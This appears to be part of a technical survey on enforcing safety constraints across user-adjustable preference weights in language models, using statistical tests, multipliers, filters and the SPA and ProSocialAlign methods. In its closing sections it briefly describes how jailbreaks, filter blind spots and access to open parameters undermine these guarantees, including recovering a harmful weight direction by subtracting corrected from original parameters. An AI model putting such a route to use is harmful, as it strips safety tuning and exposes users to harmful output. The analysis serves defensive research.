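Huang and colleagues prove that when the reward and safety models are slightly wrong, the constraint is violated by at most an amount proportional to the safety model's error. But they measure that error on the reference model's responses, where a serious mistake about a rare response barely counts. Suppose the safety model scores one harmful response 5 points too high, and the reference model gives that response once in 10,000 tries. The error is only about 0.07 by their measure. If training raises that response to 10% of outputs, the true average safety score is 0.5 below the estimate. The constant of proportionality has to be large enough to cover this growth, so a small measured error doesn't show that the constraint nearly holds.

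The prompts can also change after release. Suppose a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and 5 on jailbreaks. If 5% of the test prompts are jailbreaks, the average is −1.65 and the model meets a limit of zero. If a third of the prompts after release are jailbreaks, the average is about 0.33 and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection can weaken their guarantee in this way. A developer can run the safety test separately on each known kind of attack, with its own share of δ, but no test on past prompts covers an attack that nobody has tried yet.

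## Keeping every setting inside a safe region

A developer can restrict steering so that every available setting meets a constraint, but the strength of the guarantee depends on where the developer enforces the constraint. The developer can test settings and offer only those that pass, keep safety out of the adjustable weights, train every component or setting under the constraint, or adjust the weights during use to meet the constraint. These methods limit a violation rate or an average cost over a particular mix of prompts. Keeping a forbidden response at zero probability requires a filter, and the guarantee covers only the responses that the filter recognizes.

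### Testing a list of settings

The simplest restriction is a list of approved settings. Suppose the violation rate must not exceed 1%. If n independent responses at one setting contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the n sampled responses violates the constraint, the 95% upper confidence bound on a setting's violation rate falls below 1% at n = 299. Testing several settings requires more responses for each one, because every test is another chance for an unsafe setting to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of settings. With 11 settings, each one needs 537 responses.

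The number of settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. For weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to one:

| Objectives | Settings | Responses per setting | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 537 | 5,907 |
| 3 | 66 | 715 | 47,190 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 986 | 986,986 |

The same prompts can be reused for every setting because the correction does not require independence between settings. Within a setting, however, each response needs its own randomly drawn prompt. The bound also covers only violations that the judge detects. If the judge misses a fifth of all violations, a 1% bound on detected violations implies a 1.25% bound on actual ones.

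*Learn then test* is a general statistical procedure for building a list of settings that meet a limit on the violation rate. The developer fixes the candidate settings in advance and tests each one against the hypothesis that its violation rate is over the limit. The list contains the settings for which this hypothesis is rejected after correcting for the number of tests. With 95% confidence, every setting on the list meets the limit, so users can pick freely among them.

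The developer can avoid dividing the 5% by testing the settings in an order fixed beforehand, usually from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe setting gets onto the list only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each test then needs only 299 responses, but a test that allows no violations fails good settings too often. A setting with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and 11 such settings would all pass only 4% of the time. A test that allows five violations in 1,049 responses gives the same 95% confidence, and all 11 would pass it about 99% of the time.

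*Conformal risk control* needs less data but promises less. It applies when a single number, such as a cutoff, makes the system more or less cautious. The developer picks the least cautious value at which:

(violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With a 1% limit, 99 calibration responses are enough if none of them is a violation. This guarantees that the chance of a violation on the next prompt is at most 1%, averaged over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. The rate for the developer's particular sample could be higher, because the 95% upper confidence bound from 99 responses without a violation is about 3%.

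The method also assumes that making the system more cautious never turns an acceptable result into a violation on any prompt. Preference weights may not satisfy this. The earlier blend of two safe models was most harmful in the middle of its range. *SPA* (Yue Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) may provide a real example, in baselines that used different ratios of harmlessness to helpfulness. Average harmlessness was 9.87 at 6:4, 9.80 at 7:3, 9.30 at 8:2 and 9.90 at 9:1. Some of this may be noise, but a developer who assumed that a higher harmlessness ratio is always safer would have been wrong about 8:2. A filter that replaces any response scoring above a cutoff with a refusal meets the assumption, because lowering the cutoff can only block more responses. Conformal risk control is therefore better suited to setting a filter's cutoff than to choosing preference weights.

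These tests don't cover the gaps between tested settings. The developer can round each user's choice to the nearest approved setting instead of certifying hundreds of closely spaced points. For a user who wants something between 0.3 and 0.4, the developer can also pick one of the two at random for each response. If both settings have violation rates of at most 1%, so does the random choice, because its rate is an average of theirs. Blending the settings' parameters or multiplying their output probabilities does not guarantee that the rate stays within 1%.

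### Taking safety out of the adjustable weights

With a list of approved weights, users still trade safety against every other objective, and the list only excludes weights that sacrifice too much safety. Splitting objectives into hard and soft ones avoids this by letting users weight only the soft ones. But the multiplier λ that holds a hard objective at its threshold depends on the soft weights w, so the developer has to treat it as a function, λ*(w).

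On the earlier constructed prompt, let the soft objectives be helpfulness and detail, with the same scores as before. With β = 0.1 and a 1% limit on harm:

| Weight on helpfulness / detail | λ*(w) | Harmful share if λ stays at 0.86 | Harmful share if λ stays at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.86 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.06 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 0 / 1 | 1.25 | 33% | 1% |

Moving weight from helpfulness to detail lowers the partial answer's score from 0.6 towards 0.2 and leaves the harmful answer's score at 1. A λ that is right for a user who wants helpfulness is then far too low for one who wants detail, even though neither user changed a safety setting.

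In principle, finding λ*(w) takes little compute, because the developer can reuse the earlier calculation from the reference model's stored responses and repeat only the search for λ at each new w. The soft weights w appear only in the objective, so they do not affect whether a solution exists. If some policy meets the threshold with a margin, a suitable λ exists for every user.

That margin also gives an upper limit for the search. For every w, λ*(w) is at most the sum of the soft rewards' range and the safe policy's KL penalty, divided by the safe policy's margin. In the example, a policy that splits its answers evenly between refusals and partial answers gives a limit of about 104. This is far above the 1.25 needed, but it guarantees that the search range includes the required value.

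A developer who tabulates λ*(w) at a few points should round up between them. Halfway between the first and last rows of the table, linear interpolation gives a λ of 1.053 instead of 1.058, which makes the harmful share 1.05%. With a single constraint, the developer could also use the largest value, 1.25, for everyone, since average harm never rises with λ. At full weight on helpfulness, this lowers average helpfulness only from 0.603 to 0.599. With several constraints, however, raising one multiplier can make another constraint harder to meet. For example, a heavier penalty on dangerous detail might push the model towards vague answers that fail a limit on honesty.

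Users can still have some control over safety under this arrangement. With one constraint, any λ above λ*(w) also satisfies it, so a user could make the model more cautious than the developer requires, but never less. A school, for instance, could raise λ for its pupils.

Using λ*(w) guarantees the constraint only on average over prompts and only for an ideally trained model. One prompt can still account for most of the permitted harm, and a network that takes w and λ as inputs only approximates the ideal policy. The developer therefore still has to test the network, but the tests now check a design that should be safe at every setting, instead of searching for the safe settings in a design that also has unsafe ones.

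### Constraining every ingredient or every setting

A developer could train each ingredient model to meet the threshold and hope that the blends also meet it. Linear mode connectivity would justify this for blended parameters, but the constructed blend of two safe models violates the threshold, and some of Liu's soups had a slightly worse average cost than either of their ingredients.

The earlier bound suggests a way to keep blends within a safety limit when output probabilities are combined. If C limits how far each ingredient departs from the reference model on every prompt, a blend's harmful share on a prompt is at most e^C times the largest share among its ingredients. To keep every blend within 1%, the developer can hold each ingredient to 1% divided by e^C. That is 0.90% when C is 0.1, 0.37% when C is 1, and 0.04% when C is 3.3, as in the constructed blend. This stricter limit has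 to hold on every prompt, and ordinary training to an average threshold does not ensure that. The bound also assumes that the probabilities of whole responses are combined exactly.

A weight-conditioned policy needs a limit at every weight setting. Training it with one multiplier for all settings controls only the average violation rate across them. Suppose the limit is 1%, ten settings have a violation rate of 0.1%, and an eleventh has a rate of 10%. The average is 1%, so the pooled constraint holds, but a user who picks the eleventh setting gets ten times the permitted rate. This is safety compensation between settings instead of prompts. The developer can prevent it by giving each setting its own multiplier, updated only from responses generated at that setting.

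Another design in safe reinforcement learning makes the threshold an input, so that one policy covers a range of limits. A developer could then offer only thresholds at or below the permitted maximum. At thresholds that did not appear in training, the results depend on how the network generalizes. On the constructed prompt with all the soft weight on helpfulness, the correct λ is 0.86 for a limit of 1% and 1.09 for a limit of 0.1%. Suppose a network learned those two values and fit a straight line through them. At a limit of 0.5%, it would be slightly overcautious, with λ at 0.99 instead of 0.93. At 0.01%, however, it would use 1.11 instead of 1.32, and the harmful share would be about 0.08%, eight times the limit. Training should cover such strict limits, because a cautious developer is most likely to request them.

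### Letting the constraint set the weights during use

The developer can also leave λ to a rule that reacts to what the model has just done. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues designed such a method for problems like the monitoring task, where no fixed weights produce the right policy. In their notation r₀ is the main reward, and each other reward rᵢ must average at least cᵢ. Training comes first:

1. Draw a state and a set of multipliers λ at random.
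2. Give both to the policy, and train it with any reinforcement learning algorithm on r₀ + Σ λᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ).

The multipliers keep changing once the policy is in use:

3. Start from λ = 0 and act for T₀ steps with λ held fixed.
4. Update each multiplier by the same rule as in training to a threshold, with step size η: λᵢ rises in proportion to any shortfall of rᵢ's average below cᵢ, and falls in proportion to any surplus. Then return to step 3.

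Each multiplier records how far its reward has fallen behind. In the monitoring task, λ₁ grows while the agent spends too little time in region R1. Once λ₁ is larger than both 1 and λ₂, the policy switches from always leaving R1 to always staying there. The agent never spent exactly the required third of its time in R1 during any single stretch of ten steps, but it did on average over all stretches.

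The theorem requires three assumptions: some policy meets every requirement with a margin, |rᵢ − cᵢ| never exceeds a bound B, and the average reward in each stretch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run value. (An appendix replaces the last assumption with a suitable choice of T₀.) Under these assumptions, the long-run average of each rᵢ is at least cᵢ with probability one, and the long-run main reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. Both guarantees hold only while the updates continue. The policy at any one moment may be far from optimal, so a developer cannot choose a λ that looks good and keep it fixed.

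A policy conditioned on λ can switch behaviour at once when λ crosses a critical value, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way during use has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run, relearning took about 8,000 rollouts, during which the constraint violation kept growing.

It also allows one policy to be used with thresholds it was not trained for. The thresholds cᵢ enter the training reward only through the term λᵢcᵢ, which is the same whatever the agent does, so they do not affect which policy is best. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested a policy on a task that required the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements. This was a fairly easy test, because the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and no other reward competed with them.

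A limit on the long-run average is poorly suited to forbidden responses. Suppose a language model is allowed to give harmful responses 1% of the time, and λ changes after each response with η = 0.01. A harmful response raises λ by 0.0099, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.0001. On the constructed prompt, λ has to reach about 0.86 to hold the limit, which takes at least 87 harmful responses if λ starts at zero. Later harmless responses bring the average back to 1%, but that doesn't help the people who received the first 87 harmful ones. A larger η would shorten this phase but loosen the bound on lost reward. Starting from a high λ would also help, but only until a long run of harmless responses lowered it.

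The rule could also let one user's behaviour affect the responses other users get. If all users share one λ, a series of attacks makes the model overcautious for everybody, while a quiet period makes it more permissive just before the next attack. The method also has to measure the harm of each response to update λ, and a developer who can do that quickly enough could check the response before sending it. The theorem does not apply if the limit is zero, because no policy meets that limit with a margin.

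Other versions of the idea do aim at "never". In Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, the policy receives the cost accumulated so far, and every episode whose total cost goes over c_max is penalized in proportion to that cost. With an infinite penalty, the best policy gives such episodes zero probability. A finite penalty λ keeps their probability at or below α if:

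λ ≥ (best reward without the limit − best reward when always within it) / (α · c_max)

The always-safe policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy's expected penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it could gain by breaking the limit. Each violation adds a penalty of at least λ · c_max, which caps how often violations can happen. If breaking the limit can gain 0.4 of reward and c_max is 1, a penalty of 40 keeps violations to at most 1% of episodes, and a penalty of 400 keeps them to at most 0.1%.

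This does not make a language model perfectly safe, because its softmax gives every available token a positive probability. No setting of the network parameters can rule out a forbidden text made of those tokens. An infinite penalty would then make every policy infinitely bad, so it could not be used to choose between them. In practice, Jiang and colleagues use a finite penalty and lower it by 5% whenever recent episodes stay within the limit.

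Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, take the opposite approach and cap the penalty. Their state z records the total violation so far, and the penalty for a small further violation grows in proportion to z until it reaches a fixed maximum. With high probability, total violation after T steps then grows no faster than about √T, so the bound on average violation shrinks towards zero, halving each time T quadruples. This is among the best results of its kind, but it bounds net violation, so safe steps can cancel violations. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and the computation grows with the square of the number of states, which rules the method out for whole texts.

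### Filtering before steering

A filter can do what penalties cannot. Suppose the developer removes forbidden responses from the model's distribution and then steers among the rest by multiplying probabilities:

π_w(y) = π_filtered(y) · f_w(y) / Z

Here f_w(y) is any finite factor that depends on the user's weights, such as exp( R(y)/β ). If π_filtered(y) is zero, π_w(y) is zero for every w, so every setting is in the safe region and there is no need to search for λ or test each weight. Training under a KL penalty also preserves the zeros, because the penalty is infinite if the new model gives any probability to a response that its reference model excludes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* states in its assumptions that filtering redefines the set of available responses and that the optimization takes place within that set.

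Some kinds of steering do not keep forbidden responses at zero probability. Adding a share of an unfiltered model's probabilities makes those responses possible again. A negative exponent on a filtered model is worse, because dividing by a probability of zero gives the excluded response infinite weight. The filter also has to stay in place during use, because blending or retraining the network parameters does not preserve it.

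Real filters miss some harmful responses, and steering can increase how many get through. On the constructed prompt with β = 0.1 and all the weight on helpfulness, 98.2% of unfiltered responses are harmful. If a filter catches 99% of these and blocks nothing else, how often users receive a harmful response depends on what the system does after blocking one.

| After a block | Harmful responses reaching the user | Refusals caused by the filter |
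|---|---|---|
| The system samples again until a response passes | 35% | None |
| The system refuses | 0.98% | 97.2% |

Sampling again gives the model many chances to produce a harmful response that the filter misses. Filtering the reference model first and steering afterwards also gives 35%, because multiplying probabilities gives the same result in either order. If the system refuses instead of sampling again, the harmful share cannot exceed the filter's miss rate, whatever the user's setting. This guarantee is more useful for a steerable model, but it assumes the miss rate stays at 1% for the responses each setting favours. An attacker who finds a type of response the filter always misses can push the rate for that attack towards 100%.

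### Priority in the training data

Some methods try to build the order "safety first, then everything else" into the model instead of adding a filter. Huang and colleagues define priority alignment as meeting a safety threshold before improving helpfulness. They concede that fully optimizing harmlessness first is infeasible for a large neural network, so their method, SPA, approximates the order with preference data:

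1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses them to write an improved one.
2. SPA keeps the prompt only if the improved response has the highest score on both qualities and the scores do not vary too much.
3. Among the remaining responses, the more harmless one wins each comparison. Helpfulness decides only between equally harmless ones.
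4. The model trains on these comparisons, with more weight on pairs whose total scores differ more.

The third step is stricter than the definition. When two responses are both above the threshold, the definition ranks the more helpful one higher, but SPA ranks the more harmless one higher, even if the difference is slight. The fourth step weakens this order by adding the two scores. If one response scores 9 on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 5, SPA ranks the first higher, but both total 13, so the pair gets a weight of zero. Strict priority matters most in these direct conflicts, though they may be uncommon in the data because the improved response beats all the others on both qualities.

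With only 300 training prompts from the SafeRLHF data, SPA raised the average harmlessness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, as judged by GPT-4o. The most harmless of the four baselines with fixed ratios also scored 9.90 for harmlessness, but only 6.17 for helpfulness. Putting safety first therefore need not sacrifice much helpfulness, at least on familiar prompts.

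The same model did less well on prompts from another dataset, WildGuard. Its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A variant trained on the same kind of comparisons with ordinary DPO scored higher on both, at 9.57 and 6.25, so the special weighting did not help there.

These averages do not give a violation rate. A model would average 9.90 if 99 responses in 100 scored 10 and the other scored 0. SPA also produces a single model with no adjustable settings. A developer could use it as a safer reference model for steering, but harmful responses would still be possible, though rare, and a large enough weight on helpfulness could make them common again.

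### Subtracting a harmful direction

*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a steerable system with safety built in. Users set weights on sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness, but not on harmlessness. According to the paper, hard constraints "zero out policy-violating token paths", and the system then optimizes the five qualities within the safe set.

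The equations describe something weaker. The team fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers and computes how its parameters changed. They keep the largest changes, H′, and subtract a multiple of them from the original model:

θ′ = θ − λH′

This λ is a fixed scale, not a Lagrange multiplier. At each step, the system multiplies the corrected model's token probabilities by a power of the probabilities from a second model, which receives the user's weights. Both models use a softmax, so every token sequence has a positive probability. The subtraction makes harmful text less likely if H′ points towards harm, but the method does not rule it out.

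The attack success rates for Mistral-7B are consistent with this interpretation. The first column gives the rates for the original model with the preferences written into its prompt.

| Test prompts | Preferences in the prompt | Subtraction only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 50% | 39% | 31% |
| NicheHazardQA | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| HarmEval | 28% | 15% | 6% |
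| ProsocialBench | 19% | 17% | 8% |

The reductions are substantial, and general knowledge scores barely changed. But the first stage did not remove every harmful path. If it had, the last two columns would contain only zeros, and steering could not have increased any success rate. On HEx-PHI's malware prompts, steering after the subtraction raised the rate from 47% to 53%, though with about 30 prompts in that category, this could easily be chance.

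Llama-3-8B did much better. With the full method, the attack success rate was 0.3% on HEx-PHI and zero on the other four sets, but the original model was already at 2.3% or below on all five. With no successes on ProsocialBench's 1,400 prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 0.2% for similar prompts. Banerjee and colleagues had human judges choose suitable preference weights for each type of prompt, so these results are evidence about sensible settings. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness for a question about self-harm may get a different result.

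The second model's training data may matter as much as the subtraction. Each comparison is between two responses that passed safety checks, so the model learns what makes one safe answer more helpful or empathetic than another. This is a good precaution for any steerable system, because raising the weight on helpfulness then never directly rewards a harmful answer during training.

### Fixed rules and adjustable defaults

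AI companies make a similar division in their documents on how models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users cannot override its top-level rules, but they can change many defaults, such as tone and format. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines a short list of hard constraints with defaults that businesses can adjust within Anthropic's limits, and that users can adjust within the limits set by those businesses. The hard constraints are meant to rule out certain actions before Claude weighs its other aims. Both documents thus have the same structure as filtering first and steering second, but they only state what the companies intend. A model that has learned to follow a written rule can still break it, so the rule needs its own tests and, where possible, a separate filter.

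### Costs, changing prompts and open parameters

Users lose something under every restriction, and under some they lose more than necessary. On the constructed prompt with β = 0.1 and a 1% limit, a list of allowed weights in steps of 0.1 would keep only 4 of the 11 settings, the most helpful of which averages 0.52 on helpfulness. Training to the same limit, with a separate multiplier for that limit, gives 0.60. The list does worse because lowering the weight on helpfulness to control harm also makes the model less helpful when it chooses between refusing and giving a partial answer, both of which are harmless.

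Filters also block some harmless responses. If one response in a thousand is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, it blocks about 20 harmless responses for every harmful one it stops. A lower cutoff stops more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. These errors affect people with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous subjects the most, such as nurses asking about overdoses. A developer can offer these users a separate list of settings with its own limit and tests.

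A change in the prompts can invalidate these test results, as it can for a model without settings. Steering makes this problem worse because attackers may prefer a setting that favours helpfulness, and attacks could then make up a far larger share of that setting's prompts than of the test data. The developer should therefore test each setting on prompts from the people who use it, and repeat the test as those prompts change. A filter that refuses is less sensitive to the mix of prompts, but new kinds of attack can still raise its miss rate.

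All of these restrictions also assume that the developer runs the model. Someone who has the network parameters can ignore the list of approved settings, set λ to zero or delete the filter. Changes to the parameters themselves, such as those made by SPA, are harder to remove, but further fine-tuning can weaken them. Subtracting a harmful direction also creates a new risk. If both the original and the corrected parameters are public, anyone can subtract the corrected parameters from the original ones to get λH′, then add it to the original model. This moves the model towards the harmful copy without any harmful training data.
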